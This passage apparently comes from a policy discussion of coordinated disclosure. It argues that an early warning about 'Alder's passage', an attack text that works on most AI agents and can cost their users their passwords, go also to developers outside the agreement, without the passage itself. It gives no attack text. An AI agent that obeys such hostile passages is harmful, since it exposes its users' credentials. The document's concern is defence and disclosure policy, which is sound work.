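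Developers outside the agreement need the warnings too. If Alder's passage works on most agents, it probably also works on the agents of companies that refused to sign, including Chinese ones. The coordinator could send them the first warning, which contains advice but not the passage, on the same day as everyone else. This would weaken the incentive to join, because outsiders would get part of the benefit without any of the duties. But they would not get the test, so they would have to find the flaw in their agents themselves. Their customers had no part in the decision not to sign, and a day's warning could keep some of those customers from losing their passwords.
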